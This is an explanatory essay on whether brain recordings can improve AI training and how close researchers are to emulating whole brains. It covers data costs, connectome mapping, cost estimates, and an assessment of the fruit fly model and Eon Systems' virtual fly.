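Another brain sample is worth buying only if it replaces more labels than the same money would buy. Suppose a label costs 1 cent and an hour of scanning costs $180, or 10 cents per sample. Each sample must then replace more than 10 labels. The earliest samples replace 18 each, so the developer should start recording. After about 8.5 hours, the next sample replaces fewer than 10 labels, and the developer should stop. By then the recordings have cost about $1,540 and replaced about $2,060 worth of labels, saving roughly $520. If scanning cost $540 an hour, each sample would have to replace more than 30 labels, so the developer should record nothing.

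The saving would still be about $520 if the developer had a far larger budget for labels. That is about 0.5% of a $100,000 budget and 0.05% of a $1 million budget. Lewis and colleagues prove that, in general, the percentage saved falls towards zero as the budget grows. They conclude that brain data is worth collecting only under narrow conditions on cost, and then only as "a small auxiliary dataset". This weakens the case for using brain recordings to improve frontier models, since their developers have the largest budgets and the most data of other kinds.

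### Robustness, and how far to trust a linear model

Recordings can be worth more when the test differs from the training data. For example, the new photographs might vary mostly in ways the brain ignores, such as faint patterns in the pixels. A program trained on labels alone will have given some of these patterns weight by accident and will make mistakes as a result, while one trained with recordings has learned to discount them. Lewis and colleagues find that the percentage of labels saved is small when most of the variation in the test falls inside the brain's features, and rises as more of it falls outside them.

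This could explain why training vision models on macaque brain recordings made them harder to fool, even though similar training has often failed to improve ordinary accuracy. But this kind of robustness is limited, because learning to ignore irrelevant pixels wouldn't help a model plan an unfamiliar research project.

Lewis and colleagues also show that fitting a model to uninformative brain data can seem to improve the model, because a penalty on the weights can reduce overfitting whatever its source. Experiments that don't use shuffled recordings as a control may therefore overstate the benefit of brain data. More recordings can worsen the model's performance if the brain's features suit the task less well than randomly chosen ones.

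Real brains and large neural networks are far from linear, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge. They checked their formulas in simulations with only eight input numbers, because larger simulations were impractical. The results matched the formulas, which supports the algebra but is little evidence about real networks. Their main fMRI calculations use conditions chosen to favour brain data and assume that the program knows in advance how many features the brain has. A new stimulus every two seconds is also optimistic, because the blood response measured by fMRI is slow.

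The comparison is with a program that learns from scratch, and recordings would probably help less with a model already trained on text. But a large network can combine features in ways that a linear program can't, so a good hint about which features matter might be worth more than the formula suggests. For both reasons, it isn't safe to assume that any particular exchange rate between recordings and task examples applies to large models. A ceiling on the value of recordings is easier to believe, because any recording that matches a task imperfectly will eventually be less useful than more examples of the task itself.

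### When behaviour is not enough

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) support training AI on brain data but think researchers should find a use for it before collecting it on a large scale. They think brain data would be more useful than behavioural data if it provided more information per dollar or contained something that behaviour can't reveal.

It is hard to get more information per dollar from brain data than from other human data. Thousands of people can rate answers or label pictures online at the same time, and their responses are often less noisy than a brain scan. Mineault and colleagues cite one estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, and another that many kinds of visible behaviour convey at most about 10. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since speech is a kind of behaviour, but even 10 bits a second is hard for brain data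 to match. The table compares that figure with the rates at which researchers have decoded information from people's brains.

| Method and task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Electrodes in or on the brain, decoding speech | 8.7 to 13.3 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 |
| EEG, free spelling | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding intended movements | 0.09 |

One EEG system reached 16.9 bits a second by having people look at flickering symbols, but Mineault and colleagues consider that result less relevant to training AI. They think fMRI is close enough to be useful for trials but too expensive to scale up, because it needs special rooms, technicians and coolant for the magnets. They are more hopeful about implanted electrodes, electrodes on the brain's surface, and ultrasound, though ultrasound experiments have so far covered only a small volume of the brain.

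Most of these rates also measure how well a computer can recover what someone was trying to say, spell or do, which the person could usually supply by speaking or typing. The case for brain data therefore rests mostly on what behaviour can't reveal. Mineault and colleagues suggest moral judgement, complex emotions, the steps of a long plan, and quick reactions that people can't explain, such as avoiding a car accident. Recordings might also show when someone's private opinion differs from what they say. Good labels for these tasks may not be available at any price, in which case comparing costs would no longer count against recordings.

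Behavioural data is easy to underestimate, though, because it can include much more than simple labels. Researchers can ask people how confident they are, track their eyes or have them click on the important parts of a picture. Mineault and colleagues describe vision models that became harder to fool after training on such clicks. This robustness is one of the main benefits people hope to get from brain recordings, but collecting the clicks required only a mouse. A fair test of brain data should compare it with detailed behavioural data as well as with simple labels.

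### How much brain data exists

Because recordings are noisy, Mineault and colleagues recommend recording each person for at least tens of hours, and ideally hundreds. Most datasets fall well short. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model that predicts brain activity in response to sights, sounds and language. The model's training data included more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, according to *A New Digital Twin for Brain Activity Aims to Speed Research*, an automatically updated news summary. SciTechDaily reports that the 900 minutes of recordings used to train the mouse vision predictor came from eight mice.

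On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a much larger collection of brain data, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to record about 14,000 hours from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are paying an undisclosed sum for it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), which also notes doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science.

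| Dataset | Individuals | Total hours | Hours per individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech experiments by Moussa and colleagues | 8 people | 51 | 6.4 |
| Mouse vision predictor | 8 mice | Over 15 | About 2 |
| TRIBE v2 | 720 people | Over 1,000 | About 1.4 |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project (planned) | About 100 people | About 14,000 | About 140 |

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. Participants will have both high-resolution fMRI and MEG scans, in separate sessions. In the first round, people watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. These tasks are closer than passive listening to the thinking that Donoso wants to capture. The team also plans to measure how the accuracy of its predictor grows with more data, and to make the data freely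 available to researchers. Its stated aims are neuroscience and medicine, so AI developers would get the data as a by-product.

The number of people in a dataset can be a poor guide to its value for training AI. *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes personalised models of 6,986 people in 16 countries. Those people were resting in the scanner, so their brain activity can't be paired with pictures, sentences or decisions. The recordings can help researchers study dementia, but they are of little use for the kind of training that Lewis and colleagues analyse.

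Implanted electrodes give much sharper recordings, but mainly from people who need surgery anyway. The US company Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that rests on the brain's surface. G-MedTech's *Precision Neuroscience Demonstrates First High-Bandwidth Brain-Computer Interface Without Open Surgery* reports that, in a pilot study of five patients, surgeons placed up to four films in one person and recorded from more than 4,000 sites across 8 square centimetres, well under one percent of the surface of a human cortex. US regulators allow the film to stay in place for up to 30 days, and WVU Medicine, a hospital system working with the company, enrols patients who are already having operations for problems such as tumours or blood clots. Leaving the films in for longer would provide more hours of data per patient, but the number of patients would still depend on the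 number of suitable operations.

Expanding the supply of brain data is possible but expensive. The Digital Brain Project (2026), an international programme, chose nine teams from 58 applications and will give each up to $500,000 to collect and format human brain data. The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* complains that too much existing data is going to waste on the hard drives of individual laboratories. Even when laboratories share their data, someone has to make it compatible, and The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* argues that AI cannot do this slow work for the field.

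The largest AI models train on trillions of data points. At 1,800 samples an hour, Stanford's 14,000 hours would yield about 25 million brain samples, and it would take 40,000 such projects to reach one trillion. If the participants listened to speech at 150 words a minute for the whole time, they would hear about 126 million words, whereas a language model's training text runs to trillions. These comparisons are crude, because one fMRI image contains many thousands of measurements, although neighbouring ones largely repeat each other. They do show that recordings could not replace text, so any benefit would have to come from a small amount of unusually informative data.

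### Can synthetic recordings fill the gap?

A model that predicts brain activity can produce synthetic recordings for any number of new films or sentences. Meta offers one such model, TRIBE v2, as a way to test theories without human subjects. Donoso plans to start with synthetic recordings, which might seem to get around the limited supply of real ones.

However, a predictor knows about brains only what it learned from its training data. Let θ stand for any facts about the brain, R for the real recordings and the stimuli that went with them, and S for the synthetic recordings. If the predictor's only source of information about θ is R, then

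I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; R)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. A simpler case is a line drawn through twenty noisy measurements. Someone could read a million points off the line, and they would look much tidier than the measurements, but they would contain no further evidence about where the line should go. If engineers build the predictor on top of an existing AI model, the synthetic recordings can also pass on what that model knew, but this doesn't come from the scans either.

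Synthetic recordings can still improve training. They leave out much of the random noise in individual scans, and they can cover stimuli that no volunteer has seen. Mineault and colleagues describe a similar success with behavioural data. Researchers trained a teacher model on people's judgements of which pictures were similar, used it to generate a much larger set of human-like judgements, and fine-tuned vision models on that set. The vision models became more robust and learned better from a few examples. The teacher model had applied the information in the original judgements to many more pictures, which made that information easier for other models to learn.

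The program in the exchange-rate analysis already starts by training a predictor of recordings. Generating a million synthetic responses from that predictor would not increase N, the number of real brain samples, so it would not raise the limit on what those samples are worth. Training the next model on the synthetic responses could also teach it the predictor's mistakes.

Stanford's team has the more ambitious hope that a model forced to match fMRI, MEG and behaviour together could show brain activity in more detail than any one of those sources, perhaps rivalling implanted electrodes. Combining fMRI's spatial detail with MEG's detail in time does add information. But many different patterns of activity among individual neurons could produce the same scans, so selecting one would require assumptions. Comparing the model's predictions with recordings from implanted electrodes would show whether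 the selected pattern was correct.

### A jump or a gradual gain?

To speed up their own improvement through brain data, AI systems would need a way to get more of it. Stanford's plan would produce about 2,800 hours of recording a year. A more capable AI might design better experiments or extract more from each scan, but volunteers would still have to spend those hours in a scanner. Thousands of software experiments can run in parallel as soon as computers are available, but collecting more brain data requires more scanners, staff and volunteers.

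A sudden gain is still possible if some valuable ability shows up clearly in brain recordings but is missing from text and hard to learn from behaviour. A small dataset might then be enough, since the first recordings help most, and a developer could add the ability to a strong model in a single round of training. The linear analysis can't rule this out, because it measures how much brain data reduces the number of labels needed for a task that a model could eventually learn from labels alone. Experiments so far have found modest gains and no sign of such an ability, but few of them tested anything beyond perception and language.

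Even then, the jump would probably happen only once. Further recordings of the same kind would add less and less, so continued growth would have to come from new kinds of recordings or from ordinary AI research. Without such a hidden ability, brain data is more likely to bring gradual gains, mostly on specialised tasks where good labels are scarce.

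## How close is anyone to copying a whole brain?

Nobody has fully emulated any animal's brain, even a worm's with 300 neurons. Researchers have mapped all the wiring of worms and fruit flies, but in mice and people the largest detailed maps cover about one cubic millimetre. Unlike a brain-trained model, an emulation needs data on nearly every neuron and synapse of one particular brain.

### What would count as a copy

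An emulation has to work by the same internal causes as the brain it copies, but Zanichelli and colleagues leave the level of biological detail open because nobody yet knows which details matter. Their companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), sets a minimum. The model must include almost all of the brain's neurons (95 percent on the website, 90 percent in the full report), follow an accurate map of its synapses, distinguish between types of cell and work on the timescale of single spikes. It may treat each neuron as a point, ignoring the shape of its branches.

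This minimum does not include learning. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the project, argues that an emulation must also include hormones and similar signals, some cells other than neurons, and the changes in wiring that come with experience. No existing model has all of these. A forecast for the first emulation may therefore be too early for a copy that can form new memories.

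### Preserving and imaging the tissue

The first step is to turn a living brain into a stable block of tissue. As the animal dies, technicians pump chemicals through its brain to hold the structure in place. They remove the brain and cut it into pieces small enough for stains to soak through and for microscopes to handle. Slabs about 1 millimetre thick have worked reliably, but larger brains are harder to cut smoothly. Any tissue lost at a cut breaks the nerve fibres that crossed it. The preserved tissue contains the synapses that existed at death but no record of how they were changing.

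Imaging turns the block into a stack of pictures made of voxels, the three-dimensional version of pixels. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers need voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres to follow them. Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve anything much smaller than 250 nanometres.

Electron microscopes get around this limit by using electrons instead of light. The fastest models scan with 91 beams side by side. Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians soak it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly, until the details are visible under an ordinary light microscope.

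The table compares multi-beam electron microscopy with LICONN, a form of expansion microscopy that Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated on mouse brain tissue in 2025. The yearly volumes are calculated from imaging speeds that Zanichelli and colleagues give.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | Below 10 nanometres | About 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth |
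| Speed, in voxels a second | 100 to 200 million, allowing for stoppages | About 17 million |
| Tissue one microscope could image in a year | 3 to 6 cubic millimetres | About 1.3 cubic millimetres |
| Equipment | $0.5 million to $10 million per microscope | A standard, much cheaper light microscope |
| Molecules | Very few | Labels for chosen proteins, in the same images |
| Track record | Nearly all existing connectomes | Samples of about 0.001 cubic millimetres |

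Electron microscopy is the proven method, but only a handful of facilities own several of the fastest machines. Expansion microscopy suits emulation better in principle, because its labels can show each synapse's type. LICONN, the version that Tavakoli and colleagues used, is slow because of its microscope, so faster optics could help. Another team has imaged whole mouse brains by expansion microscopy in 24 hours per colour, but in far too little detail to trace every neuron. Nobody has yet combined that speed with LICONN's detail. Uneven swelling also distorts the tissue in large samples.

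### Tracing neurons and finding synapses

Software then traces each neuron's three-dimensional shape through the stack of pictures. If the pictures are 20 nanometres apart, an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses 50,000 of them per millimetre. A single mistake can cut off the rest of the axon or attach it to another cell, so people have to proofread the result.

Proofreading has become much faster. In 2018, researchers needed an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct one fruit fly neuron. The FlyWire project, which mapped a whole female fly brain, reduced this to about 19 minutes, though proofreading the whole brain still took 33 person-years. Human neurons are harder to proofread. In the largest human sample, removed during epilepsy surgery, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. The first release contained about 16,000 cells, of which the team had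 proofread 104.

The software also marks the synapses and works out which two cells each one joins. The resulting connectome usually gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. In a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, software found 523 million synapses.

Synapse counts are an imperfect measure of how strongly one cell affects another, because electron microscopes show few of the molecules involved. These microscopes also often miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical links only about 2 nanometres wide. LICONN can label proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses, which make the next cell more likely to fire, from inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to. It has also labelled a protein found in some gap junctions. Other researchers have made more than 20 proteins visible in one mouse sample by staining it repeatedly, but each extra round adds time and cost.

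### Recording activity and fitting a model

To get both activity and wiring from the same animal, researchers have to record its neurons before preserving its brain. They usually use optical methods, which cover the most neurons. No team has recorded 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. The best recordings last at most about a hundredth of the animal's life.

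Passive recordings also leave the causes uncertain, because many different circuits can produce the same activity. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by using light to switch on one engineered neuron and watching how the others respond. Randi and colleagues did this in worms, for 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Even a perfect connectome of a worm would therefore not be enough to predict how its nervous system works.

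Fitting a model means choosing settings for every neuron and synapse so that the program reproduces the recordings. Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a model of the fly brain with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Nobody had measured the strength of those synapses, so the team used the number of synapses between two neurons as a substitute. They relied on software predictions of whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory, and fitted a single number that scaled the strength of every synapse. They left out gap junctions and most of the slower chemical signals. Almost all of the model's settings were assumptions, though that doesn't settle whether such a model behaves like a fly.

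Researchers had enough computing power to run the largest human model but, again, not enough data to make it a copy of a real brain. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, according to Asimov Press. They had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain.

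For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues regard missing data as a more fundamental limit than computing power, although memory and the links between processors also restrict large models. The rarest data are recordings of neural activity and wiring maps from the same individual. Combining data from different animals is risky because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and worms vary less than most animals.

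Simeon and colleagues' work on worms suggests how much recording a purely data-driven approach would need. They trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity for about 20 time steps, or roughly 14 seconds. Predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take around 30 times as much data, or recordings from some 8,400 worms. A connectome might reduce the data needed by ruling out many possible connections, but nobody knows by how much.

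### Where each animal stands

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten maps of the brain or main nerve bundle, plus two of whole animals | About 150, or half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged several times; proofreading under way in 2025 | About 80 percent |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Proofread maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord | Large parts of the brain; single cells are hard to separate in the deeper areas |
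| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, mostly not proofread | About 1 million, or just over 1 percent |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain | About 100 |

Research on the fly is well ahead in mapping the brain's wiring, while research on the zebrafish is well ahead in recording its activity. Young zebrafish are easier to record with light because they are transparent, whereas fly brains contain air-filled breathing tubes that scatter and distort it. One larval zebrafish may soon provide both kinds of data. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons about once a second for two hours, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome, or wiring map, in about a year.

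In mice, recording neural activity is likely to stay far behind mapping the wiring. Light microscopes can separate individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, so they can't reach most of the living brain. Wiring can be mapped in fixed tissue, which has no such limit. Zanichelli and colleagues propose using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to mouse and human connectomes. This is sensible, but it depends on the same rules holding in mice and humans. Most neurons in the worm, the easiest animal to study, don't appear to fire spikes, so it may be the least useful guide to mammals.

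### The falling price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, published an estimate of what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Asimov Press, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of the 70 million neurons. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. The imaging budget was within the range of a large scientific project, but the cost of proofreading was the obstacle.

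Schons writes that these figures made brain emulation seem absurd to him. He now thinks researchers could map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, and he credits three advances.

Expansion microscopy is the one that makes imaging cheaper, because laboratories could use many light microscopes in place of a few scarce electron microscopes.

Protein barcodes, from the research non-profit E11 Bio, make tracing neurons easier. Viruses carry genes for 18 distinguishable proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. After staining, the combination acts like a colour that runs through the whole cell. If a section is damaged, software can match the fragments on either side of the gap by colour, even when they are hundreds of micrometres apart. If each protein is either present or absent, there are about 262,000 combinations. Many neurons in a mouse brain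 would have to share a combination, but software can usually tell them apart by position. In E11 Bio's trial, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour.

PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, reduces the cost of proofreading. Schons reports that it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour with very high accuracy. At that rate, a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take about 6.7 million hours. If people did all of this work at $20 an hour, proofreading alone would cost $134 million, more than Schons's whole budget. His budget therefore makes sense only if the hours are mostly computer time, or if barcodes and better software remove most of the remaining work.

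Nobody has shown the full saving at scale. E11 Bio tested its barcodes on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, and a whole brain is about 45,000 times larger. The LICONN sample was a tenth the size of E11 Bio's. E11 Bio expanded its tissue 5-fold and LICONN 16-fold, so neither experiment tested the complete method. It is also hard to get the genes into every neuron, because one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Schons, describe the barcoding approach as "unproven at scale".

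Past progress makes a large further saving plausible. The cost of each finished neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Schons's estimate implies about $1.40, a further 70-fold reduction, for neurons that are larger and more complicated than a fish's. A Harvard-led mouse project began with $33 million to map 10 cubic millimetres, or $3.3 million per cubic millimetre, while Schons's budget allows about $0.2 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair because part of the Harvard money was for developing tools that later projects could reuse. Even so, $100 million is better read as a target for a method that researchers still have to put together than as today's price.

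### Scaling up to a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes would need about four years, or 80 microscope-years, to scan a mouse brain. A human brain has roughly 2,500 times the volume, so scanning one would take about 200,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require 20,000 of these microscopes running continuously.

Estimates for expansion microscopy are less reliable. The ones below come from a 2026 online forum post whose writer used an AI model for much of the arithmetic. They show the rough size of the task and shouldn't be treated as a budget.

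| Requirement for one human brain | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images at 10 nanometres | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Electron microscopy | About 200,000 microscope-years | Calculated from their mouse figure |
| Cost of electron microscopy | Around $100 billion | Forum estimate |
| Expansion microscopy at the speed of LICONN | About 900,000 microscope-years | Forum estimate |
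| Expansion microscopy with much faster optics | About 16,000 microscope-years | Forum estimate |
| Cost with the faster optics | Around $4 billion | Forum estimate |

A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give half as much data on their website, 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, as one would expect if each voxel took one byte instead of two. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace. If that worked for a whole human brain, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes would shrink to 16 to 22 exabytes, still over ten thousand times the raw data from the existing human sample.

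The $100 billion estimate for electron microscopy is near the bottom of the plausible range. If each microscope lasts four years and costs as much to maintain as to buy, 200,000 microscope-years would cost between $50 billion and $1 trillion at the prices Zanichelli and colleagues give. The $4 billion estimate for expansion microscopy is less certain, because it assumes that engineers can combine LICONN's detail with optics 56 times faster. It also covers only one round of imaging, and several rounds of protein labelling would multiply the cost.

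None of these sums includes proofreading. At the 3.5 hours per neuron that reviewers spent on the human sample, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full-time for a year. A human connectome is therefore infeasible until software does almost all of this work. Barcodes would be harder to use in humans than in mice, because living neurons have to make the barcode proteins. A human donor would presumably need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

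Multiplying Schons's price for a mouse by 2,500 gives $250 billion for a human. Mass production could greatly reduce this, but even the cheapest credible mouse project would not by itself make a human one affordable.

### Timelines and the money behind them

In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, reported that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, or between 2029 and 2034. The institute did not give a budget. The animals are cheap to keep and the fly's wiring diagram is already available, so most of the money would go on recording activity, stimulating neurons and labelling molecules in the same individual animals. Zanichelli and colleagues think this work needs reliable long-term funding and dedicated engineering teams, because it is too large and varied for most university laboratories.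 They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

The worm is a reason for caution about the fly. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and an international project called OpenWorm began building a complete simulation in 2011, yet no worm model meets Schons's standard. Zanichelli and colleagues blame the recording methods of the time, which have since improved greatly. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that the other data needed can come decades after the connectome is finished.

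Schons's five years and $100 million would produce a wiring map of the mouse brain, not a working emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and billions of dollars. Current funding is closer to the bottom of that range and is spread over many groups. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a $150 million programme that supports 11 projects over five years. Its two largest projects for mapping at synaptic detail each aim to cover up to 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 percent of a mouse brain. The Harvard project, one of the two, appears to have suffered from changes in government funding in early 2025, though its technical work has continued.

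The Allen Institute says human emulation is "likely a few decades away" and would need an unprecedented financial commitment and something like an entire data centre. Schons also expects it within a few decades and says it would take an enormous investment. At $30 million a year, the average for the American programme, spending would take more than 8,000 years to reach $250 billion. Both forecasts therefore assume that costs will fall steeply, perhaps with help from AI, or that funding will grow to many times its current size. Zanichelli and colleagues think a successful mouse emulation would probably be what persuades funders to pay for a human one, so delays with the mouse would delay the human project too.

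## Which of a brain's abilities carry over into a model of it?

The case for emulation depends on a transfer assumption: if a model matches a brain at some level of detail, it will also think, learn and generalise like that brain. This combines four claims:

1. The chosen level of detail includes everything that matters for the abilities in question.
2. The available measurements determine the model's parameters, meaning the settings of its neurons and synapses.
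3. The match holds in situations that nobody measured.
4. The model changes with experience as the brain does, as well as reproducing its activity from moment to moment.

Two equations show how the claims fit together. Let x be the activity of all the neurons, w the strengths of the synapses, I the input from the senses and m the chemical signals, such as dopamine, that influence learning:

x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t), w(t))

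w(t+1) = u(w(t), x(t), m(t))

The level of detail determines what x and w include. Measurements have to supply the starting strengths w and the rule f, and f has to stay accurate for untested inputs. The function u stands for the update rules. Most current brain models leave out the second equation and keep w fixed.

Some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false. Small animals are best for testing them, because researchers can switch single neurons on and off in a living animal and compare the result with the model's prediction.

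### A fly brain built from its wiring

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that a simplified copy can keep some of the original's abilities. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, treated every neuron in the fly's brain as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Input raises or lowers the unit's voltage, which then leaks back towards its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. For neuron i:

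dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

g_i rises by w_ji whenever neuron j fires

- v_i is the voltage. It rests at V_rest, which is −52 millivolts, and the threshold is −45 millivolts.
- g_i is the input that neuron i is receiving. It fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ), while the voltage takes about 20 milliseconds (T) to leak away.
- w_ji is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. It is negative if neuron j is inhibitory.

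Suppose a spike arrives through 40 synapses. It adds 11 millivolts of input, but this fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 1.7 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so several such spikes have to arrive close together. A single spike would need about 160 synapses to make the neuron fire.

To test the model, the team activated its sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation. After the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded in only 1 simulation out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's own wiring.

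Earlier research had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to an attraction to low salt. The model also made a new prediction, that these neurons suppress MN9, though not enough to cancel the effect of a strong taste of sugar. Shiu and colleagues then activated the neurons with light in living flies and found both effects.

91 percent of the 164 predictions that the team could test agreed with experiments. Most of the tests came from a single screen, in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and recorded whether the fly extended its proboscis.

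| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 95 percent of these cell types, which is probably the source of Futurism's statement that it predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. But only 14 of the 106 types produced the movement, so someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. The model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. On the predictions outside this screen, it was right 84 percent of the time. These are excellent results for a model with one fitted number, but they concern feeding and grooming circuits, so they don't mean that the model reproduces 91 or 95 percent of what a fly does.

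The fly brain model's mistakes show which missing details matter. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, whereas many real neurons fire constantly. An inhibitory neuron can't quieten a cell that is already silent, so the model misses cases where one neuron works by releasing another from inhibition. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. When researchers disrupted neuropeptide processing in those cells, the flies behaved as they did when the cells were silenced.

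A model with only a brain's wiring and very simple neurons can reproduce some of the quick movements triggered by taste or touch, but not the behavior of circuits that depend on background activity, slow chemical signals or the animal's internal state. For example, a hungry fly reacts to sugar differently from a full one, but the model doesn't include hunger. Human thought surely depends on such states too, so reproducing a fly's reflexes is little evidence that this level of detail would be enough for reasoning.

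### What drove Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result "a copy of a biological brain", as Futurism reported, and wrote that emulating a mouse was now a question "of scale, not of kind".

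Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system as a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, and the activity spreads through the connectome. Software then reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into simple commands. NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body that other researchers had already built, carries out the commands, and its movement changes what the fly senses.

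| In the video | What the brain model contributed | What the body software contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in the oDN1 neurons, which set the speed | The coordinated movement of six legs |
| Turning | Activity in the DNa01 and DNa02 neurons | The steps that make up a turn |
| Cleaning the antennae | A response to virtual dust that spread to grooming neurons | The cleaning movements |
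| Feeding | A response to sugar that reached MN9 | The visible feeding movement |
| Seeing | Activity that had little effect on behaviour | Simulated eyes |

A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, to turn the brain's commands into steps. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, and the software reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry these commands. The team set the links between brain and body partly by hand. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Andregg says the team couldn't trace the motor neurons because the scan did not include the body.

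The video is therefore weak evidence about the brain model. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could produce much the same behaviour by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies, a brain emulation group, adds that even random signals can produce what looks like fly behaviour if the body is already programmed to walk and groom.

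The brain model probably determined when the fly ate and groomed. Shiu and colleagues had already shown, without using a body, that signals travel along the routes for these behaviors in the connectome. It is less clear what made the fly walk. A blogger who tried to reproduce the demonstration concluded in *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* that the team seemed to be stimulating a walking neuron called P9 directly. If so, the fly wasn't walking because it had sensed food. The blogger's conclusion is unconfirmed, and Eon names oDN1 instead.

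Outsiders couldn't settle the question because Eon had released only some of its code. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had published code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not for the new part, the connection between brain and body.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. He added in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that without more details, nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that the system was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

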